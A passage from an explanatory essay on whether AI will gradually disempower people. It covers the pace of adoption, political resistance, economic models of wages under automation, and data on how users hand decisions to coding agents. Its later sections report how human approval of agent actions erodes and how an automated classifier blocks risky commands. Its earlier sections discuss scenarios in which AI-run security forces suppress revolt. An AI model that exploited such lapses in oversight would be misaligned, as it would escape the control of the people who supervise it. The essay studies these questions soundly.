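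In his World Bank talk, Narayanan described a similar pattern. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even enthusiastic users often ignored the best features. Nearly a year after OpenAI added its more capable "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. These figures predate the recent spread of coding agents and may not reflect AI use today, but they show that the number of users can overstate how much people use AI.

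Many companies have cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, published in January 2026, 21% said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% said they had done so because of AI they had put to use.

Official filings also show few layoffs caused by AI. In March 2025, New York began asking companies that report mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor found that by late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes. Its layoffs affected 46 of the roughly 25,000 people covered by the filings.

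These figures are limited evidence of AI's total effect. Companies may not fill in the form accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that firms mostly respond to AI by hiring fewer people, which doesn't show up in layoff notices.

The economists who spoke to Warsh also warned that white-collar workers might go through something like the "China shock", the rapid loss of American factory jobs after imports from China surged. Average use of AI can be low even when people in a few occupations use it very heavily.

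Working hours are also a poor measure of how much authority AI has. An AI system can reject a loan application in a second, and a bank that automated all such decisions might barely change the national figures. Walmart's negotiating software is another example of deep use in a narrow area. The evidence on hours and layoffs is fairly reassuring about the speed of automation, but it doesn't show how many decisions firms have already handed over to AI.

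### Feedback that slows the process down

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes each problem worse but hardly any that limits it. In their scenarios, he says, people are "relatively static onlookers" who watch society move towards catastrophe.

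In the earlier example of a law requiring human review of rejected loans, automated banks used their profits to defeat the law and then grew richer. Jedlička would also expect the law's defeat to provoke opposition. Rejected borrowers might organise, a newspaper might take up their case, and a party looking for votes might bring the law back.

Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could redirect the process. One is interpretation, since people act on what they believe is happening. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Likewise, he thinks the political effect of a layoff depends less on its real cause than on what the public blames for it.

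Companies may therefore be creating more opposition to AI than their own use of it justifies. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 job cuts and credited AI, although it was under financial pressure after more than tripling its staff during the pandemic. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble. Crediting AI may please investors, but the public also hears that AI is taking their jobs.

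Mobilisation happens when people organise to act on such beliefs. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, facing a resistance movement of people who have lost work or independence. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. The loyalists would have more money, so mobilisation could also speed AI up.

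Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds and along different paths under different political systems. The European Union has stronger protections for workers and stricter AI laws, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate, and the United States mostly relies on voluntary measures. This is a reason to doubt that the permanent disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe would be global, though a government that controls AI tightly may still give its citizens very little influence.

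Jedlička's last mechanism is reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat. People who feel that AI is watching them or telling them how to live may rebel against it. But people also grow attached to machines, so households might react differently to the same product. In a study Jedlička cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and treated them as a source of safety while their mothers were away.

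Jedlička calls the result a possible "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical point when AI progress becomes explosive. A social singularity would come earlier, if people became so convinced this point was near that their reaction changed how AI developed. Predictions of disempowerment could then help prevent it.

The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who did consider resistance and thought AI-run security forces could keep a revolt from succeeding. But Jedlička is right that they spend little time on the conflict itself.

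But he offers no probabilities, and he accepts that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades. He also thinks disempowerment could proceed much as Kulveit and colleagues describe for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it. By then, on their account, protesters would have lost much of their leverage. His mechanisms are good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but we can't infer from them whether people would win.

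### Resistance from the Luddites to the midterms

There is clearer historical evidence that people resist new technology than that their resistance succeeds. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods. Farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

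The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 went better for the workers. The writers stopped work for almost five months, demanding rules on AI among other things. Their new contract let studios keep using AI but barred them from crediting it as a writer or requiring writers to use it.

The writers won partly because the studios still needed them, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. So the case is good evidence that workers can set limits early on, but not that they could still do so once AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much.

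Voters also have leverage through their ballots, which count whether or not anyone needs their labour. AI was a newly prominent issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

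AI probably didn't decide the election. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in Transformer, found that AI seemed to swing votes only in some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. In this case, money from AI companies did not buy the political protection that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

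Some politicians want to go much further than safety rules. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. According to Reason magazine, Casar later named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Recursive self-improvement is close to the closed loop Narayanan wants to regulate. Neither ban has become law, and President Trump could veto either one if Congress passed it.

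The public clearly plays an active part, as Jedlička argued. But a narrow ban on self-improving AI would not stop a company from replacing its purchasing staff with an existing AI agent. Broad anger about jobs and electricity bills might lead to laws that cover such ordinary decisions, or it might fade once Congress had banned something that frightened people.

### Whether delay is enough

One reply is that slow adoption only postpones the outcome. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 response to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. Theahura thinks the whole disagreement depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, only better. If it will, no jobs will remain for people, however long the transition takes.

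That goes slightly too far, because people might still reserve some jobs and decisions for themselves, by law or from preference. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people will move to new tasks as machines take over old ones. They describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's, but say they don't know what comes after it.

Even so, a delay of decades could change the outcome if people used it well. Legislatures would have time to see the effects of delegation and correct mistakes, and workers could retrain or acquire shares in the new companies. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slower change can provide valuable time, as long as preserving the status quo doesn't become an end in itself. Without such preparation, a slow loss of influence might be harder to resist than a fast one, because action would not seem urgent in any single year.

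The other reply is that countries which hold AI back will lose to those that don't. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) recounts President Trump telling world leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins at "super intelligence" wins. *ai is not normal technology* similarly warns the United States against slowing its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Rajan expects AI companies to tell governments that regulation helps rival countries, and concedes that they will be partly right. He still expects strong political pressure to intervene if AI causes widespread hardship.

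This reply is stronger against some restraints than others. A country that stopped all advanced AI research might well fall behind militarily, but one that required a human to review rejected loan applications would probably lose little, and its banks would all face the same rule. Hospitals and law firms serve mostly local customers. International competition is therefore a serious obstacle to broad bans, but a rather weak reason to leave ordinary domestic decisions to AI.

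### What each side should expect to see

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, new capabilities should still take a long time to affect whole industries, even as models improve. Surveys would keep finding wide but shallow use, and companies whose software engineers no longer write code would still employ people to decide what to build. Repeated surveys of the same firms would be more informative than user counts or models' test scores.

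New companies may provide an earlier test. A firm founded around AI agents has no old departments to reorganise and few habits to unlearn. If such firms quickly took most of the market from established insurers or retailers, the old companies' slow adaptation would no longer protect anyone. If customers stayed with the established firms because they trusted those firms more, as Rajan expects, the case for slow diffusion would be much stronger.

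Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for Jedlička's argument, because people whom AI could easily persuade to act against their own interests would be unlikely to organise to defend those interests.

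Whether new laws last will show how much the pushback achieves. If a country required human review of important decisions and companies still took the requirement seriously ten years later, despite foreign competition, that would support Jedlička's view. The evidence would favor Kulveit and colleagues if governments passed such laws after each scandal and then weakened them whenever the affected companies threatened to leave.

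## Does human work keep its value?

Slow adoption would give workers time to adjust, but the value of their work once AI has spread would depend on whether some tasks are still done by people and how much the rest of the economy relies on those tasks. If machines did everything except repair the power grid, the people who repaired it could demand high wages and stop the whole economy with a strike. Poets would have no such power if poetry were the only work left to people.

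### When a task goes to a machine

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to a model built by economists at the AI company Anthropic, uses a nurse as an example. AI can't bathe her patients, but it can help her draft discharge instructions, and it may record vital signs or order the ward's supplies by itself. She may also gain tasks, such as checking how well an AI system decides which patients to treat first.

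In models of this kind, a firm gives a task to capital (a machine or an AI system) when capital does it more cheaply. Capital gets the task if

r / m < w / h

where r is what the machine costs per hour, m is how much of the task it completes in that hour, w is the worker's hourly wage and h is how much the worker completes.

Suppose a firm's buyer earns $40 an hour and handles 10 orders an hour, so each order costs $4. An AI agent uses $6 of computing an hour and handles 3 orders, at $2 each. The firm will use the agent even though it is slower. If a chip shortage raises the price of computing to $15 an hour, each order costs $5 and the firm keeps the buyer. So AI can replace people who work faster than it does, but people can also keep tasks that AI is able to do when computing is expensive enough.

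Wages then depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can use more of one task in place of another. With an elasticity of 0.5, if a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, its relative use rises by only about 5%, so total spending on it falls.

Imagine an economy with only two tasks, designing buildings and constructing them, each of which accounts for half of all spending. AI multiplies the number of designs by ten, while people construct as much as before. If output starts at 1 and the elasticity is 0.5, output becomes 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1), or about 1.8. Other elasticities give very different results:

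| Elasticity of substitution | Output (1 at the start) | Builders' share of income (50% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 24% |

When the elasticity is low, construction limits output, so builders can charge a lot for their work. Even an unlimited number of designs would only double output. When the elasticity is high, extra designs raise output even without extra construction, and most of the income goes to whoever owns the design software.

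The builders end up richer in all three cases, but only because machines can't build. If robots later constructed buildings cheaply, the income from this bottleneck would go to the robots' owners.

### One formula, two answers

The lowest estimates of AI's economic effect come from a short multiplication. The productivity gain is roughly the share of tasks that AI affects times the cost saving on each of them. Daron Acemoglu used this method in 2024, and so did Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets their inputs side by side:

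| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or about 0.0066. Aghion and Bunel's is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or about 0.068. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

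The tenfold gap comes from three smaller differences that multiply together. Aghion and Bunel use a share of exposed tasks three times Acemoglu's, a share of profitable tasks about twice his, and a cost saving about one and a half times his. Changing only the share of exposed tasks to 60% would raise Acemoglu's estimate to about 2%.

The formula also doesn't show who receives the gain. If AI does a $100 task for $95, the economy saves $5, but the worker who did the task loses $100 of income. If the same worker instead uses AI to do the task for $95, the productivity gain is the same, but the worker keeps the task. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for cases where AI displaces many workers but saves little. A low estimate of productivity growth is therefore not in itself good news for workers.

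### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models both the size of the gain from AI and who gets it. Anthropic, an AI developer, published the paper in September 2026. In the model, AI can take over tasks only in "cognitive" occupations, such as management, the professions, sales and office work, which employ about 62% of American workers. It affects everyone else, including electricians and cooks, indirectly.

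They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so tasks that AI can't do become bottlenecks, as construction did in the example. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, which differ mainly in these assumptions about 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
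| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost reduction when AI does or assists a task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI use that automates rather than augments | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated ones | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The modest scenario's first inputs are close to Acemoglu's. Some other figures have a basis in data. About half of the conversations on Anthropic's chatbot website look like automation, as does about three quarters of the use of its models through other software. The figure of 50 new tasks is close to the US record from 1987 to 2017. In the four decades before that, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones. The extreme scenario assumes that this long pattern stops completely.

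The next table gives the main results for the start of 2030. Each figure, except the labour share and unemployment, is the difference from an economy without AI, which would grow by 2% a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| All income from work | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
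| All income from capital | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Workers outside cognitive occupations gain because AI makes their work scarcer relative to everything else. For example, if architects and planning offices finish their work faster, more construction projects can start, and builders' wages rise. But a laid-off software engineer can't quickly become an electrician, so unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9% in the extreme scenario.

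### Where the extra income goes

In the extreme scenario, the economy is almost a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group earn about the same. Suppose the economy without AI produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. With AI it produces 132.4. Workers receive 45.2% of that, or 59.8, and owners receive the other 72.6, about 81% more than they would have without AI.

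Korinek and colleagues add up wages directly and find that workers gain 0.5%. Average wages rise by 9.7%, but only 88.1% of the labour force has a job, compared with 96.2% without AI. Multiplying 1.097 by 88.1/96.2 gives 1.005, so job losses cancel nearly all of the wage increase.

A transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% ahead. That is roughly the size of the American pension and health programmes Social Security and Medicare combined. No country has made transfers on this scale in response to a new technology. Whether owners would agree to it is a political question, like the one that divides Davidson and his critics.

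Workers would do much better if firms could quickly build more data centres, power stations and other capital, even with the same amount of work automated. In the main version, a 1% rise in what capital earns leads to 3% more capital. If it led to only 1% more, capital would stay scarce, and average wages in the extreme scenario would end up 9.2% below the path without AI. If firms could add any amount of capital at an unchanged price, wages would end up 30.1% above that path.

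Whether AI harms workers mainly through lower pay or through unemployment depends on how fast pay can fall. If cognitive wages adjusted at once, they would end up more than 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay adjusted very slowly, those who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Low unemployment alone would therefore not mean that AI was doing workers little harm.

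### What the 2030 scenarios leave out

The most important omission is robotics. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects only cognitive tasks, which rules out the automation of jobs such as electrician and cook. This assumption is reasonable for the few years to 2030, which is largely why their analysis stops there. The 33.6% wage gain outside cognitive work could disappear if capable robots became cheap.

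The model also leaves out weak demand. Laid-off workers spend less, so shops and restaurants may lay off staff too, even if AI does none of their work. The extreme scenario could therefore understate unemployment. Spending on new data centres would raise demand, but the model leaves that out too.

Politics is also missing. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* gives examples such as opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development. Such resistance could keep the economy near the modest scenario. Politics could also favour the owners of capital, especially if their share of income rose as quickly as it does in the extreme scenario.

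The model doesn't track individuals, so a lawyer who becomes a plumber immediately earns the average wage outside cognitive work, with no loss for inexperience. Feedback from AI research is also weak, because better AI doesn't speed up the automation of further tasks unless the user assumes it will. The first simplification understates the losses of displaced workers, and the second may understate the likelihood of rapid change.

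According to Anthropic, economists who read an early draft disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what the data show. Some also doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. The model can't determine whether they would, because it takes the amount of automation and the number of new tasks as given.

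### When wages rise and then collapse

Two of the assumptions matter much more over a longer period, because machines may eventually do physical as well as cognitive tasks, and the stock of machines can keep growing. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies what happens to wages as an economy approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to do every task people can do.

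They describe wages as the result of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Imagine 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 400 machines, where one machine does as much as one worker at any task it can perform. With an elasticity of 0.5, their equations give these results:

| Tasks machines can do | Workers per human task | Machines per automated task | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
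| 0 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines supply plenty of everything they can do and people concentrate on the rest. As fewer tasks are left for people, workers crowd into them and wages fall, even though output is still growing. Once machines can do 80% of tasks, a worker is no scarcer than a machine and earns the same, even though the other 20% of tasks still need people.

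Adding machines can reverse the fall in wages. If the economy builds another 400 machines while 20 tasks still require people, the wage recovers from 1 to about 2.8, because those tasks are again the scarce ones. The wage can't recover this way if machines can do all 100 tasks, because new machines then compete with workers on every task.

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race:

- If machines take over a constant small fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at about 2% a year and wages rise for ever.
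- If they can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. Output ends up growing at 18% a year while wages stand still.
- If they can do everything within five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If AI quickly automates a large group of tasks but others resist it for much longer, wages collapse and start to recover around the ninth year.

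The two middle cases differ from the last one in whether a long tail of human tasks survives. Nobody knows how long this tail is. Korinek and Suh favour measuring a task by the computing power a machine needs to do it, and they point out that the brain's capacity is finite. On that measure the tail must end somewhere, although law or custom could still reserve some tasks for people.

Limited natural resources make the outlook worse for workers. Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals, which accounts for a tenth of income. The shortage keeps capital from accumulating fast enough, so even in their slowest scenario, wages peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25.

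### Decent wages without bargaining power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less pessimistic about wages but more so about influence. He assumes that computers can eventually do all valuable work, including physical work through machines, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Producing energy and food might be bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and design might be supplementary.

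He argues that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. If people alone did any of it, their limited numbers would hold back an economy in which everything else was growing, so giving that work to computers too would be profitable. People can still help with the bottleneck work or do supplementary work.

The cost of computing then limits pay. If an AI system can do an accountant's work for $50,000 a year, employers have no reason to pay the accountant more, however rich the economy becomes. Pay is also limited for a waiter whose work nobody has automated, because at a high enough wage the restaurant would automate it. Total pay therefore stops keeping up with the economy, and the share of income that goes to workers approaches zero.

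Even so, Restrepo shows that workers' combined wages end up at least as high as before AGI. He imagines a small group of workers who move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If their current wages were lower than their old ones, the move would increase total output, because they would produce more in the zone than they now contribute outside it. An efficient economy has already used every such opportunity, so current wages can't be lower.

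The argument depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. If people in the zone also need land and energy, they have to bid against the AI economy for them, the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that wages and income from land together would still rise, but this does little for someone who owns no land.

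Restrepo reaches a different conclusion about wages from Korinek and Suh because he makes a different comparison. In the table of 100 tasks, the wage is 1 with no automation and 1 again at the end, so workers lose only what they gained in between. Restrepo likewise starts from an economy in which computers do nothing. Today's workers already benefit from working alongside computers, so their wages may fall below the current level even if his result holds. He also finds that total wages can drop suddenly along the way if progress in algorithms, rather than a shortage of computing power, determines when each task is automated.

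Restrepo's title refers to people no longer being needed for production, even if they are well paid. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI economy their absence would barely matter. This is close to relative disempowerment, and even with high wages it would remove the implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues think keeps institutions serving people.

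The world may be far from this end point. According to figures Restrepo cites from 2023, all computers together could perform about as many calculations per second as 1,000 to 100,000 human brains, while there are billions of human workers. This comparison is crude, since AI may need far less computing than a brain for many tasks.

### Whether any essential work stays human

Restrepo's conclusion depends on every essential task being automated. Things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, can be very hard for machines, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if some essential physical task stays human and the elasticity between physical and cognitive work is 1, workers permanently keep a fixed share of income. If physical work accounts for 30% of the value of output, for example, they get 30% however much computing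 power grows. With a lower elasticity, their share would rise towards 100%, as the builders' share did.

Checking AI's work could be another bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification, not automation, limits growth. If companies add AI workers much faster than people can check their work, some of the apparent output will be worthless or harmful. This is a good reason to expect skilled reviewers to earn more for a while. But the argument supports a lasting human role only if AI never becomes reliable enough to check other AI, and only if customers or courts make companies pay for what they fail to check.

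*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses history to estimate how long such bottlenecks, or "weak links", might slow growth. Charles Jones, who also worked on the 2030 scenarios, and Christopher Tonetti find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Automating a task therefore helps mainly because a fast-improving machine replaces a slowly improving person. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have missed 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did.

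Their projections depend heavily on which historical pattern AI follows. If it follows that of American business as a whole, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both cases, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear.

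These dates are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks companies had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic". A projection from seven decades of business data may also be a poor guide to AI that can learn many occupations at once. But the basic mechanism is plausible, and it is consistent with software companies still needing engineers to decide what to build. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point about mathematics, where a computer can invert a matrix instantly but somebody has to choose which one.

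Weak links benefit workers only while human labor is the weak link. A shortage of electricity or chips would slow growth just as much, but it would benefit the owners of power stations and chip factories.

### Work that people reserve for people

Society could also keep some tasks human on purpose. Korinek's Bank of England lecture *Transformative AI* (2026) distinguishes temporary barriers to automation from roles that might last. Unwritten knowledge, distrust of machines and legal restrictions may all give way as AI spreads. More durable reasons to want a person include real human connection, religious practice, the human identity of athletes and artists, and the need for someone to oversee AI.

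Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic" for jobs, such as priest and judge, that society reserves for humans even after machines can do them. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even if all other work is automated. Suppose workers receive 60 of an economy's total income of 100. If the economy then grows to 1,000 and people spend a tenth of their income on human services, the workers who provide those services receive 100, more than all workers received before.

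The income of people in these jobs would depend on others wanting to buy from a human, and increasingly on what the owners of capital wanted. Restrepo expects this preference for humans to weaken once an AI therapist or doctor is much better than a human one. Most of these jobs would also bring little bargaining power, since a strike by footballers or priests would not cut off essentials such as electricity. Overseeing AI is the exception, as long as the overseers can actually refuse to approve what it does.

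Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could also benefit workers a great deal as AGI approached, but the economy would give up a growing share of its output. A country would have to accept being poorer overall to keep its people's work scarce, and competition with other countries would make that harder.

### What the labour market shows so far

Workers' share of American income fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios. That figure is not directly comparable with the 60% in the 2030 scenarios, which is a conventional round number. The share had already fallen by just over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980, mostly before modern AI existed. The new low is consistent with a shift of income towards capital, but it doesn't show that AI caused the shift.

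AI has had little effect on employment so far, even though people use it much more than they did. Studies of starting wages in occupations exposed to AI give mixed results. Korinek and colleagues suggest this may be because the effects are small, as in the modest scenario, or because the economy is at the very beginning of a much more extreme one.

The three scenarios' starting figures show why it is so hard to tell. For mid-2026, they all assume that AI can affect 14% of tasks and that people or firms use it for a tenth of those, so AI is involved in only 1.4% of all work. By the multiplication used earlier, that raises productivity by 0.25% to 0.4%, which is easy to miss among an economy's ordinary ups and downs. Nearly all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027.

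Healthy wages today are not strong evidence against a later collapse. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise before they fall. We could infer more from present wages if we knew how many tasks people were likely to keep doing.

Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. Another sign would be how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. A job search in the United States normally lasts about three months. If former office workers began to take much longer, or could find only office jobs that paid less, the more disruptive scenarios would become more likely, even if overall unemployment stayed low.

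## Do people and firms hand over decisions as well as tasks?

Employment and wage figures can't show who makes a firm's decisions. A shipping company might let software plot every route while its captains decide whether to sail into a storm. Another firm might keep all its staff but have them approve whatever the AI suggests. The second firm would appear to rely less on AI in these figures, even though its staff had handed over more of the decisions, so researchers need other evidence to measure delegation.

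### From advice to action without approval

People can hand a decision to AI in steps, as the manufacturer's purchasing agent illustrates:

| Step | What the agent does | What the buyer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Lists three suppliers and their prices | Which one to use, or whether to buy at all |
| Approval by a person | Fills in an order and waits | Whether to send it |
| Action within limits | Sends any order below a set amount | The limit, and all larger orders |
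| Action without approval | Buys whatever the factory is likely to need | The agent's general goals |

A company's buyer has to form an opinion about an AI's advice before she can act on it, but she can approve an order the AI has prepared as long as she notices nothing wrong. She may therefore stop judging the orders long before the company stops asking her to.

Saving time is one reason to move to the next step. Some of the best data come from Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic that writes and runs software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. At that rate, a developer who gets 150 requests a day and takes 20 seconds on each would spend 50 minutes a day to reject four or five. About 62% of users have at some point bypassed the requests or told the program to stop asking about system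 commands.

Trust also grows with use. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had used it about 750 times. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to monitor the agent and step in when there is a problem, rather than check every step.

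A product's default settings can lead people to hand over decisions without choosing to. Claude Code used to ask for approval unless the user changed the setting. In August 2026 Anthropic reversed this default for individual and small-team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A second AI system now checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. A rise in actions taken without the user's approval was fairly good evidence of trust before the change, but it is weaker evidence now because the count includes users who never opened the settings.

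Anthropic supports the new default with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers rejected the command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

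Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and people may take more care with their own projects. But other researchers share the concern. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that repeated requests for approval may make users pay less attention. If they are right, a company that drops these requests gives up little control, because its staff had mostly stopped exercising it.

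### Deciding what to do and deciding how

Users scrutinize plans much more closely than single actions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures this division of labour more directly, using about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

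The users who knew most about their task handed over the most work. One instruction from an expert typically led to about 12 actions by the AI, compared with about five for a novice. By the strictest measure, experts also succeeded more than twice as often as novices. When the AI works independently for a long stretch, it can therefore be because the user knows exactly what she wants, so this is poor evidence that she has given up her judgement.

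The line between what to do and how to do it is less clear outside software. Suppose the manufacturer tells its agent to rank suppliers by reliability. If the agent chooses to measure that by counting on-time deliveries over the past three years, every new supplier ends up at the bottom. The choice of measure is technically about how to do the task, but it determines who gets the contracts. It may also be harder to check than code, which a programmer can often test, because the purchasing manager may never learn which suppliers she missed.

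Research described in Fortune (2026) suggests that people who let AI choose the task rarely keep control of how it is done. It sorted professionals by who made each of these two decisions. Some made both themselves, others chose the task but gave AI much of the control over the method, and "self-automators" gave up both. Nobody let AI choose the task and decided the method alone. A fall in users' 70% share of planning decisions would therefore be a much more worrying sign than a further fall in their share of execution decisions.

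Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab analysed roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. In more than half, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. But Anthropic (2026), which gave the lab access to the data, reports that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted the result before using it. In most cases, then, people are using AI more for serious work but remain in charge of it.

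Businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models also seem to keep people involved. In a sample of almost a million actions from late 2025 and early 2026, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. The share with human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for highly complex ones, so there was less supervision where mistakes would be harder to spot. Almost half the actions were in software engineering, so the sample is a weak guide to lending, hiring or public administration.

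### Staff who check the AI's work

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found companies moving staff from doing tasks to supervising them. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) summarises their study of more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. The team interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan.

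The investment firm MFS explored a tool that drafts proposals for new clients from text its experts have approved, and staff then correct the drafts. An insurer wants its field agents to review risk information that AI has gathered instead of searching the manuals themselves. A technology company uses a language model to sort customers' questions, but older software sends a fixed reply to each type of question because the company couldn't predict what the model would write.

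These companies keep different amounts of control. The technology company has decided every reply in advance. The insurer's agents would still judge each property, but they would rely on facts the AI had selected and might never see a rule it left out.

Supervising machines can be skilled and well-paid work, as in the control room of a nuclear power station, or it can be tedious checking. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect of AI on the skills that jobs require. They also found that companies used similar tools in very different ways, and they take this as evidence that managers can choose how AI changes work. Managers have this freedom now, but they may have less of it later if competition puts the slower arrangement at a disadvantage, as it did for the two boards that dropped their reviews.

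The companies began to discuss agents only near the end of the study. Armstrong and Shah see agents as an incremental change from older office software, which handled routine steps and passed exceptions to a person.

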